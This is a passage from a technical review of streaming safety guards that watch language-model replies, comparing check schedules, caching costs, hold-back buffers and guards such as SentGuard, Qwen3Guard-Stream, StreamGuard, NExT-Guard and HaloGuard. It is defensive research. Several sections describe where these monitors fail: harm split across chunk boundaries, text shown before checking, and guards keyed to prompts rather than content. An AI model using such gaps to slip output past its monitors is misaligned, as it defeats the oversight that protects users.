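Escalating prompts to the encoder when the first guard's confidence is below 0.70 removes none of the false alarms, because the first guard is more than 70% confident in all of them. They disappear only when a third of the prompts go to the encoder. The first guard's confidence is a weak basis for choosing which prompts to escalate because it differs from the guard's actual accuracy by 13 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point for the encoder.

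Chen nevertheless used a threshold of 0.70 in a live test. The cascade escalated 7 of 130 prompts, made one error and flagged none of the 48 harmless prompts. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The larger stored test, which had a false-positive rate of 2.52% at the same threshold, is probably a better guide.

The live cascade took 41.6 milliseconds on average, somewhat less than the 50.6 it would take to send every prompt straight to the encoder. The encoder itself needs only 21.8 milliseconds, but the live system takes another 28.8 to pass a prompt to the accelerator. Faster transfer between the processors would remove the cascade's advantage, because its first guard alone accounts for 38.9 milliseconds, longer than the encoder needs.

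A limit on the average time also allows some long waits. The 7 escalated prompts took 89.5 milliseconds each, more than twice the average.

Neither of Chen's guards works well outside the kind of prompt it was trained on. On 2,100 questions from SafetyBench-ZH, a broader Chinese benchmark, the cheap guard was right 53.3% of the time and the encoder 56.8%, or 65.1% after Chen added general safety examples to its training. A guard that never flagged anything would have been right 67% of the time, because two thirds of the questions are safe.

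## At which points in a reply can a guard check, and what does each schedule cost?

A cascade reduces the number of exchanges that reach an expensive guard. An operator can also run a guard less often within each reply. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, define a schedule as the list of token positions at which the guard checks a reply:

Γ = (γ_1, γ_2, …, γ_K), where 1 ≤ γ_1 < γ_2 < … < γ_K ≤ T

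Suppose a guard makes K checks on a reply of T tokens. At the k-th check, it judges the prompt and the first γ_k tokens of the reply. The software must decide whether to check at a position using only the text up to that position, because the rest doesn't exist yet. For example, it can check after every full stop, but it can't plan a check for just before the first harmful sentence.

A guard can check a reply at every token, on the schedule (1, 2, …, T), or only once, when the reply is finished, on the schedule (T). Between these extremes, it can check after fixed chunks, as in (200, 400, 600, …, T), or at the ends of sentences, whose positions differ from reply to reply.

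### Re-reading the prefix or keeping the cache

The cost of a schedule depends heavily on whether the guard starts from the beginning at each check. A guard that checks a 1,000-token reply every 100 tokens and re-reads the whole prefix each time reads 100 tokens, then 200, and so on up to 1,000, or 5,500 in total. In general, with K evenly spaced checks,

tokens read = T × (K + 1) / 2

A guard that keeps its cache between checks processes each token once, so it reads 1,000 tokens under any schedule.

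| Schedule for a 1,000-token reply | Checks | Tokens read, re-reading | Tokens read, keeping the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished reply only | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Every 200 tokens | 5 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Every 100 tokens | 10 | 5,500 | 1,000 |
| Every 10 tokens | 100 | 50,500 | 1,000 |
| Every token | 1,000 | 500,500 | 1,000 |

For a guard with 8 billion parameters, the usual formula gives 16 trillion operations with the cache. Re-reading takes 88 trillion with a check every 100 tokens and about 8,000 trillion with a check at every token, which is 57 times what a watched model with 70 billion parameters needs to write the reply. These counts leave out the guard's instructions and the user's prompt. If those take up 500 tokens, ten checks without a cache read another 5,000 tokens.

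Many servers already reuse cached numbers between requests, so a guard may not need special software to keep its cache. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on the security of such caches, reports that a server can reuse them only for the opening tokens that two inputs share. A guard's input meets this condition from one check to the next if the instructions come first, then the prompt, then the growing reply. If the operator puts anything that changes near the top, such as the number of the check, the server must reprocess everything after it.

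Encoders such as the DeBERTa student in HarmAug can't reuse earlier computation this way, because each new token changes the numbers computed for the earlier ones. But they are small enough that reprocessing the text at each check can still take less computation than running a larger guard with a cache. A 435-million-parameter encoder that checks the 1,000-token reply every 100 tokens needs about 5 trillion operations, less than a third of what the 8-billion-parameter guard needs with a cache. Checking at every token would take 435 trillion. The encoder needs fewer operations than the cached guard as long as it checks no more often than about every 28 tokens.

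The cache also takes up memory for as long as the reply lasts. In tests by Zibakhsh and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-Stream added 2,049 MiB, of which 910 MiB held the cache for one conversation of about 8,000 tokens. Conversations can share the parameters, but each one needs its own cache, so 64 conversations of that length would need about 57 GiB of cache.

Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, timed both approaches on a much simpler guard, which searches for fixed text patterns instead of running a model. One version kept track of partial matches between chunks, and the other searched the whole prefix again each time. With 64-character chunks, doubling the length of the text roughly doubled the first version's time and nearly quadrupled the second's. On a text of 16,384 characters, the first took 30 milliseconds and the second took 97. With 512-character chunks, searching the whole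 prefix again was faster, at 12 milliseconds against 29, because it used Python's well-optimized search engine and had few searches to run. This suggests that re-reading can be faster when checks are rare, though Frost tested one set of patterns on one machine, and his company sells the product that uses those patterns.

### What a longer interval saves when the guard keeps its cache

With a cache, checking less often doesn't reduce the number of tokens the guard reads, but it can reduce the time the guard takes. HaloGuard 2.0, an open guard with 0.8 billion parameters, keeps its cache and gives a score at every token. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports 22.2 milliseconds per token for one reply on an H100. With 64 replies at once, each step took 23.7 milliseconds, or 0.37 milliseconds per token. The step time barely changed as the reply grew from 128 to 1,024 tokens,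 partly because 18 of the guard's 24 layers store a summary of fixed size instead of a cache that grows with the reply.

The 0.37 milliseconds is each reply's share of the processor's time. Each reply still waits 23.7 milliseconds for its next score, so the guard can't keep up with a watched model that writes more than about 42 tokens a second. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes what happens when the guard scores one token while the watched model writes the next. If the guard is faster, most of its work adds no delay. If it is slower, and the software holds each token until the guard has scored it, text reaches the user at the guard's speed. The paper measured Llama 3 8B writing a token every 9.8 milliseconds, so holding tokens for HaloGuard 2.0, as timed on the H100, would cut the speed of a model that fast by more than half.

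HaloGuard spends most of each step starting operations on the processor, and Lenin and colleagues expect better serving software to shorten the step substantially. Checking less often would also save time, because a guard with a cache can read several new tokens in one pass. Following 64 replies at once took only 6.7% longer than following one, so reading ten tokens of a single reply together would probably take little longer than reading one.

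A guard that writes its verdict as text must write a new one at every check, and the cache doesn't reduce that work. This is another reason to check less often.

### Holding text back or showing it first

The operator must also decide whether the user sees new text before or after the guard has checked it. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for adding guards to an application, offers both. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* lists these settings:

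| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| chunk_size | 200 | number of new tokens in each check |
| context_size | 50 | number of tokens from the previous chunk that the guard reads again |
| stream_first | True | the user receives the text before the check |

With the defaults, the first check covers tokens 1 to 200, the second covers 151 to 400 and the third covers 351 to 600. The 50-token overlap is for sentences that cross a boundary. One chunk might end with "The easiest way into a house while the owners are away is" and the next begin with "through the back window, which is rarely locked." The second half looks harmless on its own, but the overlap puts both halves in the same check.

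If the guard re-reads only the last 50 tokens before each new 200-token chunk, it reads 200 + 4 × 250 = 1,200 tokens for a 1,000-token reply, almost as few as with a cache. Only those 50 tokens have to stay in memory between checks. But at the second check the guard no longer has tokens 1 to 150, so it can miss harm that depends on them. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, and warns that 128-token chunks reduce the delay but can miss violations spread over several chunks.

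Frost points out that no fixed overlap is long enough for every pattern. If a pattern needs one phrase at the start of a line and another at the end, a reply can always contain more text between them than the overlap covers. His guard avoids this because it tracks how much of each pattern it has already matched. A model that reads the whole prefix, or keeps its cache, also has the earlier text available.

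By default, the software shows text before the guard checks it. If the guard then flags a chunk, the stream ends with an error message, but the user may already have read the whole chunk. NVIDIA leaves the application to handle text already on the screen.

Setting stream_first to False creates a hold-back buffer, which keeps each chunk from the user until the guard has passed it. The user then waits for the model to fill the first chunk and for the guard to check it:

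time to first text = chunk size / writing speed + time for one check

At 50 tokens a second, the default 200-token chunk takes four seconds to fill. NVIDIA's sample configuration for maximum safety holds back chunks of 300 tokens, which would take six seconds. A reply shorter than 300 tokens would get a single check at the end, as it would with streaming turned off. With 50-token chunks, the wait would be one second plus the check, but the guard would run four times as often as with the default.

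NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that, across 20 requests to GPT-4o, the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. The test used the default settings, which send text to the user before checking it. A hold-back buffer with the same chunk size would probably lose most of the time saved.

### SentGuard's checks at punctuation marks

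SentGuard uses much smaller chunks than NeMo Guardrails and holds each one back until its 4-billion-parameter guard has checked it. While the watched model writes one chunk, the guard checks the prefix that ends with the previous chunk. If the prefix passes, the software releases the previous chunk to the user.

Yu and colleagues call the chunks sentences, but their software also splits the text at commas. An average chunk is about 10 tokens long. The software makes no exception for abbreviations, decimal numbers or computer code, so a full stop inside a web address also ends a chunk. In a long passage without punctuation, the user would see nothing until the next mark.

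#### Training on incomplete replies

A guard trained only on complete replies gets little training in judging prefixes. The researchers therefore built StreamSafe, a dataset of about 8,900 complete conversations and 52,600 partial ones. Some conversations come from Aegis 2.0. For the rest, the researchers generated potentially harmful requests and had language models write both safe and unsafe replies.

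In each unsafe reply, an annotation marks the sentence where the harm first appears. Prefixes that end before that sentence are labelled "safe". The full reply and up to three prefixes that end shortly after the harm begins are labelled "unsafe". From each safe reply, the researchers took one early prefix and the full text. By contrast, Anthropic's first streaming guard learned to treat even an innocent opening as harmful if the full reply was harmful.

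Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard first on complete conversations, then on a mix of complete and partial ones, weighting the loss on partial conversations four times as heavily. Adding the partial conversations raised the share of unsafe replies it caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7% on WildGuardTest, and from 66.9% to 89.8% on StreamSafe. The gains continue at later sentences, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that the guard didn't simply become quicker to flag everything. But a lower threshold would also raise detection at every sentence, and they don't give the false-positive rate of the version trained only on complete conversations.

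#### Early detection and false positives

The researchers tested eight guards by revealing each reply one sentence at a time. They counted an unsafe reply as detected within two sentences if the guard flagged either of the first two prefixes. The table gives unweighted averages over five test sets.

| Guard | Detected within 1 sentence | Within 2 | Within 4 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
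| SentGuard (4B) | 80.1% | 90.5% | 94.8% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 74.5% | 80.1% | 88.4% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 69.7% | 77.9% | 89.1% | 18.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 63.8% | 73.7% | 79.7% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 55.0% | 69.6% | 83.0% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.2% | 66.3% | 81.4% | 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.9% | 58.1% | 71.7% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40.2% | 53.6% | 70.1% | 9.0% |

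SentGuard has the highest detection rates and the lowest average false-positive rate. One of the five test sets, StreamSafe, comes from the same sources as SentGuard's training data. The replies in StreamSafe include the model's reasoning before the answer, and several guards trained on finished replies raise many false alarms on them. Llama Guard 3, for example, flags 59% of the safe replies.

Without StreamSafe, SentGuard's advantage is smaller but still clear. On the other four sets, it detects 90.7% of unsafe replies within two sentences, with a false-positive rate of 8.1%. The best comparison is Qwen3Guard-Stream, which is built to check every token. It has almost the same false-positive rate, 8.5%, but detects only 77.8% of unsafe replies within two sentences.

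The results behind these averages differ widely between test sets. SentGuard's false-positive rate is 4.5% on WildGuardTest but 15.2% on Safe-RLHF, which would be far too high for a public chatbot if ordinary traffic produced similar results. Yu and colleagues counted the label "uncertain" as a flag in these tests. An operator could reduce false alarms by letting uncertain prefixes through, but detection would then come later.

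The test also counts sentences from the start of the reply, not from the point where the harm begins. A guard gets full credit for flagging the first sentence of an unsafe reply, even if that sentence is harmless and the guard reacted only to the user's request. So the detection rates don't measure how quickly a guard flags harmful text once it appears.

On finished replies, SentGuard is about as good as the best of the other guards. Its average F1 over all five sets is 88.7, against 88.5 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 88.3 for WildGuard. If StreamSafe is left out of the average, SentGuard scores 86.2, slightly below Qwen3Guard at 86.8 and WildGuard at 86.5. Its main advantage is in judging incomplete text, which seems to come mostly from the training data. When the researchers trained models with 3 to 30 billion parameters in the same way, each detected 89.6% to 89.8% of StreamSafe's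 unsafe replies within two sentences.

#### Waiting time

Yu and colleagues compare three ways of running the guard. Suppose the reply has N tokens in M chunks, the watched model writes v tokens a second, and each check takes D seconds. The time to complete the reply is then:

one check at the end: N/v + D

writing stops for each check: N/v + M × D

checks overlap with writing: N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D, with Δ = max(0, D − N/(M × v))

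Here Δ is how long a check keeps running after the watched model finishes the next chunk. The last check has no next chunk to overlap with, so it always adds D.

In their example, a reply has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. If the watched model waits for each check, the checks add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. If it keeps writing during the checks, at 160 tokens a second, each chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, so each check finishes before the next chunk is ready. The total delay is then 36 milliseconds, the same as for a single check at the end. This remains true up to about 278 tokens a second, where writing a chunk takes as long as checking one.

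At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes 31.25 milliseconds, and each check takes 4.75 milliseconds longer than that. The formula gives 15 × 4.75 + 36, or about 107 milliseconds, but the paper's figure is 102.5. That matches 14 overlapping checks instead of 15, so it is probably a counting error. The difference has little effect on the comparison.

The researchers simulated all these delays by replaying replies from their test data at set speeds, and didn't time a live system. The formula treats every chunk as average in length. At 160 tokens a second, the watched model writes a three-token chunk in 19 milliseconds, but the guard needs 36 milliseconds to check it. The guard can catch up during a longer chunk, but a run of short ones would delay the text. The formula also uses the same D for every check, although a guard that re-reads the prefix takes longer as the reply grows.

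The formulas measure the delay at the end of the reply, but users also notice the delay at the start. With SentGuard, the first text appears after the watched model has written a chunk and the guard has checked it. This takes about 99 milliseconds when the model writes 160 tokens a second and 536 milliseconds when it writes 20. Waiting to check the complete reply once would delay the first text by about one second at the faster speed and eight seconds at the slower.

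Overlapping the checks keeps them from delaying the reply but doesn't reduce the computation. SentGuard still makes 16 judgements on the 160-token reply and writes a verdict for each. If it re-reads the prefix every time, it reads a total of 1,360 reply tokens instead of 160, and the instructions and prompt 16 times.

Stopping an unsafe reply early saves some of the watched model's computation. SentGuard's first flag came after 4.7% of the tokens on WildGuardTest, saving an average of 451 tokens per unsafe reply, and after 26.7% on BeaverTails, saving an average of 64. But if only one reply in a thousand is unsafe, saving 451 tokens on each unsafe reply averages out to less than half a token per reply across all traffic.

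### Exstill's case for a dedicated chip

Operators might not need to limit the number of checks if each one took almost no time. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) claim that a chip from their company, Exstill, would make such limits unnecessary. They argue that a graphics processor is badly suited to writing a verdict of 10 to 15 tokens because memory fetches slow decoding. Exstill's design builds the structure of one small model into the circuits and stores the model's parameters and caches on the chip. An operator could load new parameters for a new task, but couldn't run a model with a different structure.

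| Model size | 14-token verdict on an Nvidia B300 | On Exstill's design |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 26.8 ms | 0.70 ms |
| 4 billion parameters | 39.0 ms | 1.00 ms |

(The B300 result also suggests that SentGuard's 36 milliseconds covers little more than its safety label. SentGuard has 4 billion parameters too, and its full output, which adds a risk level and categories of harm, can run to 64 tokens.)

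Nobody has built the chip yet, so its times are its designers' estimates from simulated circuits, whereas the B300's times are measurements. Manohararajah and Thangarasa ran the B300 with standard serving software, and they estimate that careful tuning would cut the chip's advantage by about half, which would still leave a large, twentyfold difference.

The times also exclude reading the text, which is a more serious limitation for frequent checks because reading takes longer when a guard re-reads a long prefix. Guards such as HaloGuard 2.0 and the probes write no verdict, so these figures can't be used to estimate how much the chip would help them. Each chip holds only 12 conversations at a time with the smaller model and 4 with the larger, at about 16,000 tokens each, so a busy service would need many chips.

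Manohararajah and Thangarasa trained their own guards for the design. In their tests, the larger one came within a point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B's average F1 and flagged 9.8% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 23.8% for Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. Those tests used complete prompts and replies, so they don't measure how well the guard would judge a reply after every few words. Using less compute per check also wouldn't stop false alarms from building up over many checks. In the deployment they describe, the guard still checks a long reply only every few hundred tokens.

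## How early in a reply can a guard tell that it is unsafe?

Even a guard that took no time at all could not flag harm before the watched model had written it or begun to lead up to it. Suppose a reply turns harmful at token 120, and the guard's score first passes its threshold at token 135. With a check every 50 tokens, the checks at tokens 50 and 100 find nothing, and the guard flags the reply at token 150. If the score stays high once it has risen, then

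delay = (d − o) + (γ − d)

Here o is the onset, the token at which the harm begins, d is the token at which the guard would first flag the reply, and γ is the first scheduled check at or after d. In the example, the delay is 30 tokens, with 15 from o to d and 15 from d to γ. Checking at every token would remove the delay from d to γ, but no schedule can remove the delay from o to d. The checks at tokens 50 and 100 used compute but could not have caught the harm, and in a safe reply each would be another chance for a false alarm.

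A guard may also predict that a reply will become harmful. In that case d comes before o, and the user need not see any harmful text. Researchers disagree about whether guards should attempt this kind of prediction, and it is often unclear whether an early flag reflects a prediction of harm or only the presence of an alarming word.

### Why guards trained on finished replies misjudge prefixes

The opening of a reply is often ambiguous. Lenin and colleagues give the example of "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a procedure. A guard trained only on finished replies has always had the full text available, and it classifies a prefix as if the reply ended there.

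Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained four models on finished replies and then ran each one on every prefix of the test replies. They counted a reply as harmful once the model had flagged k of its prefixes, choosing k between 1 and 10 on validation data. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful replies and the F1 for safe ones.

| Model | Macro F1, finished replies | Macro F1, prefixes | Safe replies flagged, finished | Safe replies flagged, prefixes |
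|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (0.4B) | 96.4 | 93.2 | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 6.7% | 36.8% |

The paper's results suggest that the guards flag too many safe replies, whereas the paper says this mismatch makes them stop harmful replies late. When checking prefixes instead of finished text, the 7B model caught more harmful replies (98.4% against 92.3%), but it also flagged more than a third of the safe ones. Some of these false alarms would occur with any guard that checks a reply hundreds of times. The limit on k may also have hurt these models, since a model that misreads an ambiguous opening can flag ten prefixes in a row within ten tokens.

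### Labelling the harmful words

The obvious remedy is to train the guard on prefixes, but this requires deciding which prefixes are harmful. Li and colleagues built a dataset for this called FineHarm, with about 29,000 prompts and replies. They took replies from an existing dataset and generated more with a model that had no safety training. A language model then labelled each sentence as harmful or safe. In the harmful sentences, the researchers marked every noun, verb and adjective as harmful and left words such as "of" and "the" as safe. They chose this rule after two other methods gave poor labels. One compared each word's probability under aligned and unaligned versions of the same model, and the other asked a strong language model to pick out the harmful words.

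The guard they trained on FineHarm, the Streaming Content Monitor, scores each token as it arrives. During training, a second scorer judges the whole reply from its last token, and the loss ties the two together:

loss = α × L_token + (1 − α) × L_reply + β × L_logic

L_logic = −ln(1 − h + h × m)

L_token and L_reply are ordinary cross-entropy losses, h is the probability that the whole reply is harmful, and m is the highest probability given to any single token. When h is 0.9, raising m from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers L_logic from 1.66 to 0.09. The guard therefore learns that a harmful reply must contain at least one harmful token. The developers remove the whole-reply scorer before deploying the guard.

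The monitor stops a reply after k harmful tokens. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. With the best k, the 1.5B monitor had a macro F1 of 97.9, almost matching the 98.2 that the same model scored on finished replies. The 7B monitor scored 97.5 and flagged only 2.3% of safe replies. The paper's largest reported gain, nearly 19 points over the 7B model judging prefixes, is probably exaggerated, because that model scored unusually low even on finished replies.

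On average, the monitor read the first 18% of a harmful reply's tokens before stopping it. It stopped about half of the harmful replies within the first 10% and more than 80% within the first 30%. Harmful replies in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, or four sentences. Like SentGuard's results by sentence, this figure is measured from the start of the reply. Li and colleagues did not compare where the monitor stopped with where the harm began, so the figure doesn't show whether the stops were prompt or premature.

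FineHarm is also easier than real traffic. The researchers kept a safe reply only if the language model found no harmful sentence in it. They started with 29,564 safe replies and ended with 16,245, so they seem to have removed many of the replies most likely to cause false alarms. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested the 7B monitor on replies from three other datasets. The monitor's F1 for unsafe replies averaged 74.5, slightly below that of most other streaming guards in the paper.

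### Finding the first unsafe token

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes another way to label prefixes, for finding the point where a reply becomes unsafe. The researchers had several language models continue each prefix of an unsafe reply, then used Qwen3Guard-Gen, a guard that reads whole replies, to classify the results. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or "controversial" (a label for content that only some operators would block), the prefix became a candidate.

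Relying on continuations alone would mark some prefixes as unsafe too early, because a model may write something harmful after a harmless opening. A larger language model therefore checked each candidate again, with instructions to consider only the text so far and not to predict the rest. The first token to pass both tests marked the boundary. Tokens before it were labeled safe, and later tokens kept the label of the full reply.

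Qwen3Guard-Stream, the guard trained on these labels, has two small classifiers, or heads, on top of one language model. The prompt head classifies the user's prompt once it ends, and the other head classifies the reply at every token. The guard flags a reply only when two tokens in a row are classified as unsafe or controversial, so that a single stray token doesn't trigger it.

The table compares the F1 of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which judges finished replies, with that of Qwen3Guard-Stream.

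| Size | English replies | Chinese replies | Replies in 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 82.0 → 79.2 | 84.9 → 81.9 | 74.2 → 70.6 |
| 4B | 83.7 → 81.8 | 87.3 → 84.9 | 78.1 → 75.5 |
| 8B | 83.9 → 81.1 | 87.1 → 85.0 | 77.6 → 75.8 |

Qwen Team puts the streaming version's average loss at around two points, and for replies it is about 2.6. Judging incomplete text doesn't explain all of this, because the streaming version also lost 0.2 to 1.8 points on English prompts, which both versions read in full before judging. Some of the loss probably comes from replacing a written verdict with a small classifier. The averages for both versions use whichever treatment of "controversial" text gave the better score on each test set, a choice that an operator can't make in advance.

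To test the timing, annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 replies. In nearly 86% of them, the guard's first flag fell within the marked sentence. This is weak evidence of precise timing, because *Predict, Don't React* reports that the marked sentence is the reply's first sentence in 91% of cases. A guard that flagged every reply at its second token, regardless of content, would therefore score about 91%.

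Qwen Team ran a second test on 569 replies that included the model's reasoning before its answer. The guard detected unsafe content in 66.8% of them within the first 128 tokens. Reasoning is less orderly than a finished answer, and a model may discuss a harmful request at length before it complies or refuses.

### Predicting the rest of the reply

StreamGuard, the guard in *Predict, Don't React*, does what Qwen Team's second judge was there to prevent, and predicts what will come next. It estimates how harmful the reply is likely to become:

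V(prefix) = average harmfulness of the likely continuations

For some prefixes in the training data, the researchers generated 16 continuations, four from each of four Llama and Qwen models. Qwen3Guard-Gen judged each completed reply, and the average of its judgments became the training target. If it judged 12 of the 16 harmful, for example, the target would be 0.75. At the end of the original reply, the target was that reply's own label.

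The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, so a guard that looks for a boundary may call it safe. StreamGuard should give it a high score because the likely continuations are harmful. When the reply so far is only "The", StreamGuard should give it a low score, even if the reply later turns harmful.

The researchers tested StreamGuard on the same 813 replies. They counted a flag as on time if it came before the end of the marked sentence. They also measured how often each guard flagged safe replies from XSTest, a set of harmless exchanges that use words common in dangerous ones.

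| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | Safe XSTest replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard-8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard's share of late flags did not fall, and its 2.7-point gain in on-time flags nearly matches the 3-point drop in missed replies, so the gain seems to come from catching more replies rather than catching the same ones sooner. Flags that come far too early also get full credit in the test. The XSTest results show that the 8B guard isn't just flagging more of everything, but the 3B version flagged 6.0% of the safe replies, compared with 4.9% for the 4B Qwen guard.

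Across six sets of replies, StreamGuard-8B had an average F1 of 81.9 and Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B had 80.4. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which reads finished replies, had 83.6. StreamGuard-8B therefore closed nearly half of the gap between the two Qwen3Guard models. Predicting the continuation may not explain all of this gain, because StreamGuard-8B and Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B also differ in their training data and underlying models.

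The forecasts depend on which models write the continuations. With continuations from Llama 3 8B alone, 93.8% of flags came on time and the guard flagged 5.2% of safe XSTest replies. With Qwen2.5 7B alone, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. The model that the guard will watch may not resemble either one. After the same prefix, one model may write a recipe and a more cautious model may write a warning, but StreamGuard gives the prefix the same score in both cases.

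Training on the most harmful of the 16 continuations, instead of the average, raised on-time flags to 95.1% but also raised false alarms on XSTest to 6.8%. Training on the least harmful one lowered on-time flags to 82.5% and false alarms to 4.1%.

The targets are attached to pieces of text rather than to one model's tokens, so the researchers could reuse them for guards built on other models. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma guard trained on the reused targets missed 3.5% of the 813 unsafe replies and had an average F1 of 81.3 on the six test sets.

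### Taking the signal from a guard for finished replies

Generating and judging 16 continuations for many prefixes takes a lot of compute. Fang and colleagues label no tokens at all. They argue that a guard for finished replies must already collect evidence of harm as it processes the text, so its activations at each token should contain that evidence.

NExT-Guard extracts this evidence with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a token's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features. Nearly all the features are zero at any one token, and single features often correspond to recognisable concepts. To find the features related to harm, the researchers ran safe and unsafe examples through Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. For each example, they recorded the highest value that every feature reached, because harm often appears in a short phrase. They then gave feature j the score

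s_j = (mean in unsafe examples − mean in safe examples) / (spread in unsafe examples + spread in safe examples)

where the spread is the standard deviation. A feature that averages 6 in unsafe examples and 2 in safe ones, with spreads of 3 and 1, scores (6 − 2) / (3 + 1) = 1. NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. At each token, it multiplies each feature's value by its score, adds up the results and stops the reply if the total passes a threshold.

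The method still needs labels for whole examples, but not for tokens. Fang and colleagues call it training-free because it can use a published autoencoder for the guard's base model, but they report training an autoencoder on Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B itself for their main experiments. The signal may not depend much on the guard's safety training, since features from the middle and late layers of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, gave F1 scores of 80 to 85 on three datasets. Features from an early layer scored about 20 points lower.

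NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 84.3 on replies across three test sets, compared with 77.0 for the best of the other streaming guards. The lead comes almost entirely from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the other guard 63.7. The two were level on Aegis2.0, and NExT-Guard was 3.4 points behind on BeaverTails. NExT-Guard's features were chosen using examples from public safety benchmarks, so they may have suited SafeRLHF's definition of unsafe.

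The comparison also seems to count "controversial" text as safe when it scores the Qwen guards. On Aegis prompts, for example, the paper gives Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B an F1 of 75.0, while Qwen Team reports 76.0 with controversial text counted as safe and 91.4 with it counted as unsafe. With the stricter setting, Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B would average 90.7 on the three prompt sets, about the same as NExT-Guard's 90.8. NExT-Guard would still lead on replies because of SafeRLHF, by 5.4 points instead of 7.3. NExT-Guard's results show that a guard for finished replies can work on a stream without token labels, but they are weak evidence that it works better than guards trained for streaming.

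### Guards that judge the prompt instead of the reply

A guard can also flag harmful replies early without using the content of the reply. Lenin and colleagues found that the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 did this. In each unsafe training reply, they had labelled the tokens before the harm began as safe. But 98% of those replies were harmful from the first token, so the guard could get a low loss by classifying from the prompt alone.

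A set of 332 matched pairs of replies revealed the problem. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe.

| First version's verdicts | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Flagged only the harmful reply | 13.9% |
| Flagged both | 45.8% |
| Flagged neither | 40.4% |
| Flagged only the safe reply | 0% |

The guard never flagged only the safe reply in a pair, as a guard making careless errors sometimes would. This suggests that it was responding to what the two replies had in common. On the harmful replies, its first flag came a median of 40 tokens before the harmful content began. In a test that used only harmful replies, these early flags would have looked like successful predictions of harm.

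To correct the guard, the researchers wrote 106,043 new replies in matched pairs. About half of the harmful ones begin with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. Because the researchers generated the safe and harmful parts separately, they knew exactly where the harm began. They trained a copy of the guard on these replies, with extra weight on the tokens near that point, and then averaged the copy's parameters with those of the first version.

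HaloGuard's average F1 on six sets of replies rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and its false positives fell from 1,465 to 912. With 0.8 billion parameters, it now matches Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which reads finished replies. The comparison favours HaloGuard because the researchers designed the new training replies partly around its errors on the same six sets, although they kept the test examples out of the training data. HaloGuard also trails the best guard on four of the six sets and misses 30% of the harmful replies in WildGuardTest.

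Averaging the two models made the guard worse at catching harm that starts partway through a reply. In an earlier round of training, averaging lowered recall at such onsets from 72.6% for the corrected model alone to 47.6%, but raised average F1 from 76.3 to 81.0. An operator who chose by F1 would therefore pick the averaged model, which misses more of the harm that only a streaming guard can stop in time.

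HaloGuard applies its stopping rule after every token, at 0.37 milliseconds per token with 64 replies in parallel. It flags the reply if

p_t ≥ 0.975, or both p_(t−1) and p_t ≥ 0.70

where p_t is the probability of harm at token t. The first condition lets the guard catch a harmful answer of a single token, and the second catches harm that builds up gradually. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short hold-back buffer for the most dangerous subjects, because even a prompt flag comes after some harmful text.

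### Is an early flag foresight or a false alarm?

Fang and colleagues treat a flag before the onset of unsafe text as an error. They chose 300 replies in which the unsafe passage was easy to locate, and annotators marked the tokens that carried an explicit risk. The researchers recorded how far into each reply each guard raised its first flag, as a fraction of the reply's length. NExT-Guard's first flags were distributed much like the marked onsets. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B and the 7B Streaming Content Monitor flagged many more replies near the beginning than NExT-Guard did, before any unsafe text had appeared. Fang and colleagues conclude that training on token labels makes a guard react to keywords.

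Comparing distributions is a weak test of timing. Suppose the harm begins at 20% of one reply and 60% of another, and a guard flags the first at 60% and the second at 20%. The flags and the onsets have the same distribution, but the first flag is late and the second is premature. Fang and colleagues published a graph of the distributions but not the gap between flag and onset in each reply. Early flags can also have causes other than keywords, as HaloGuard's first version shows.

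*Predict, Don't React* treats flagging a reply before the violation as the goal, because the user may already have read the first dangerous instruction by the time a guard detects it. StreamGuard may therefore be working as intended if it often flags text that is still harmless, whereas Qwen3Guard-Stream would be departing from its training labels, which mark such text as safe.

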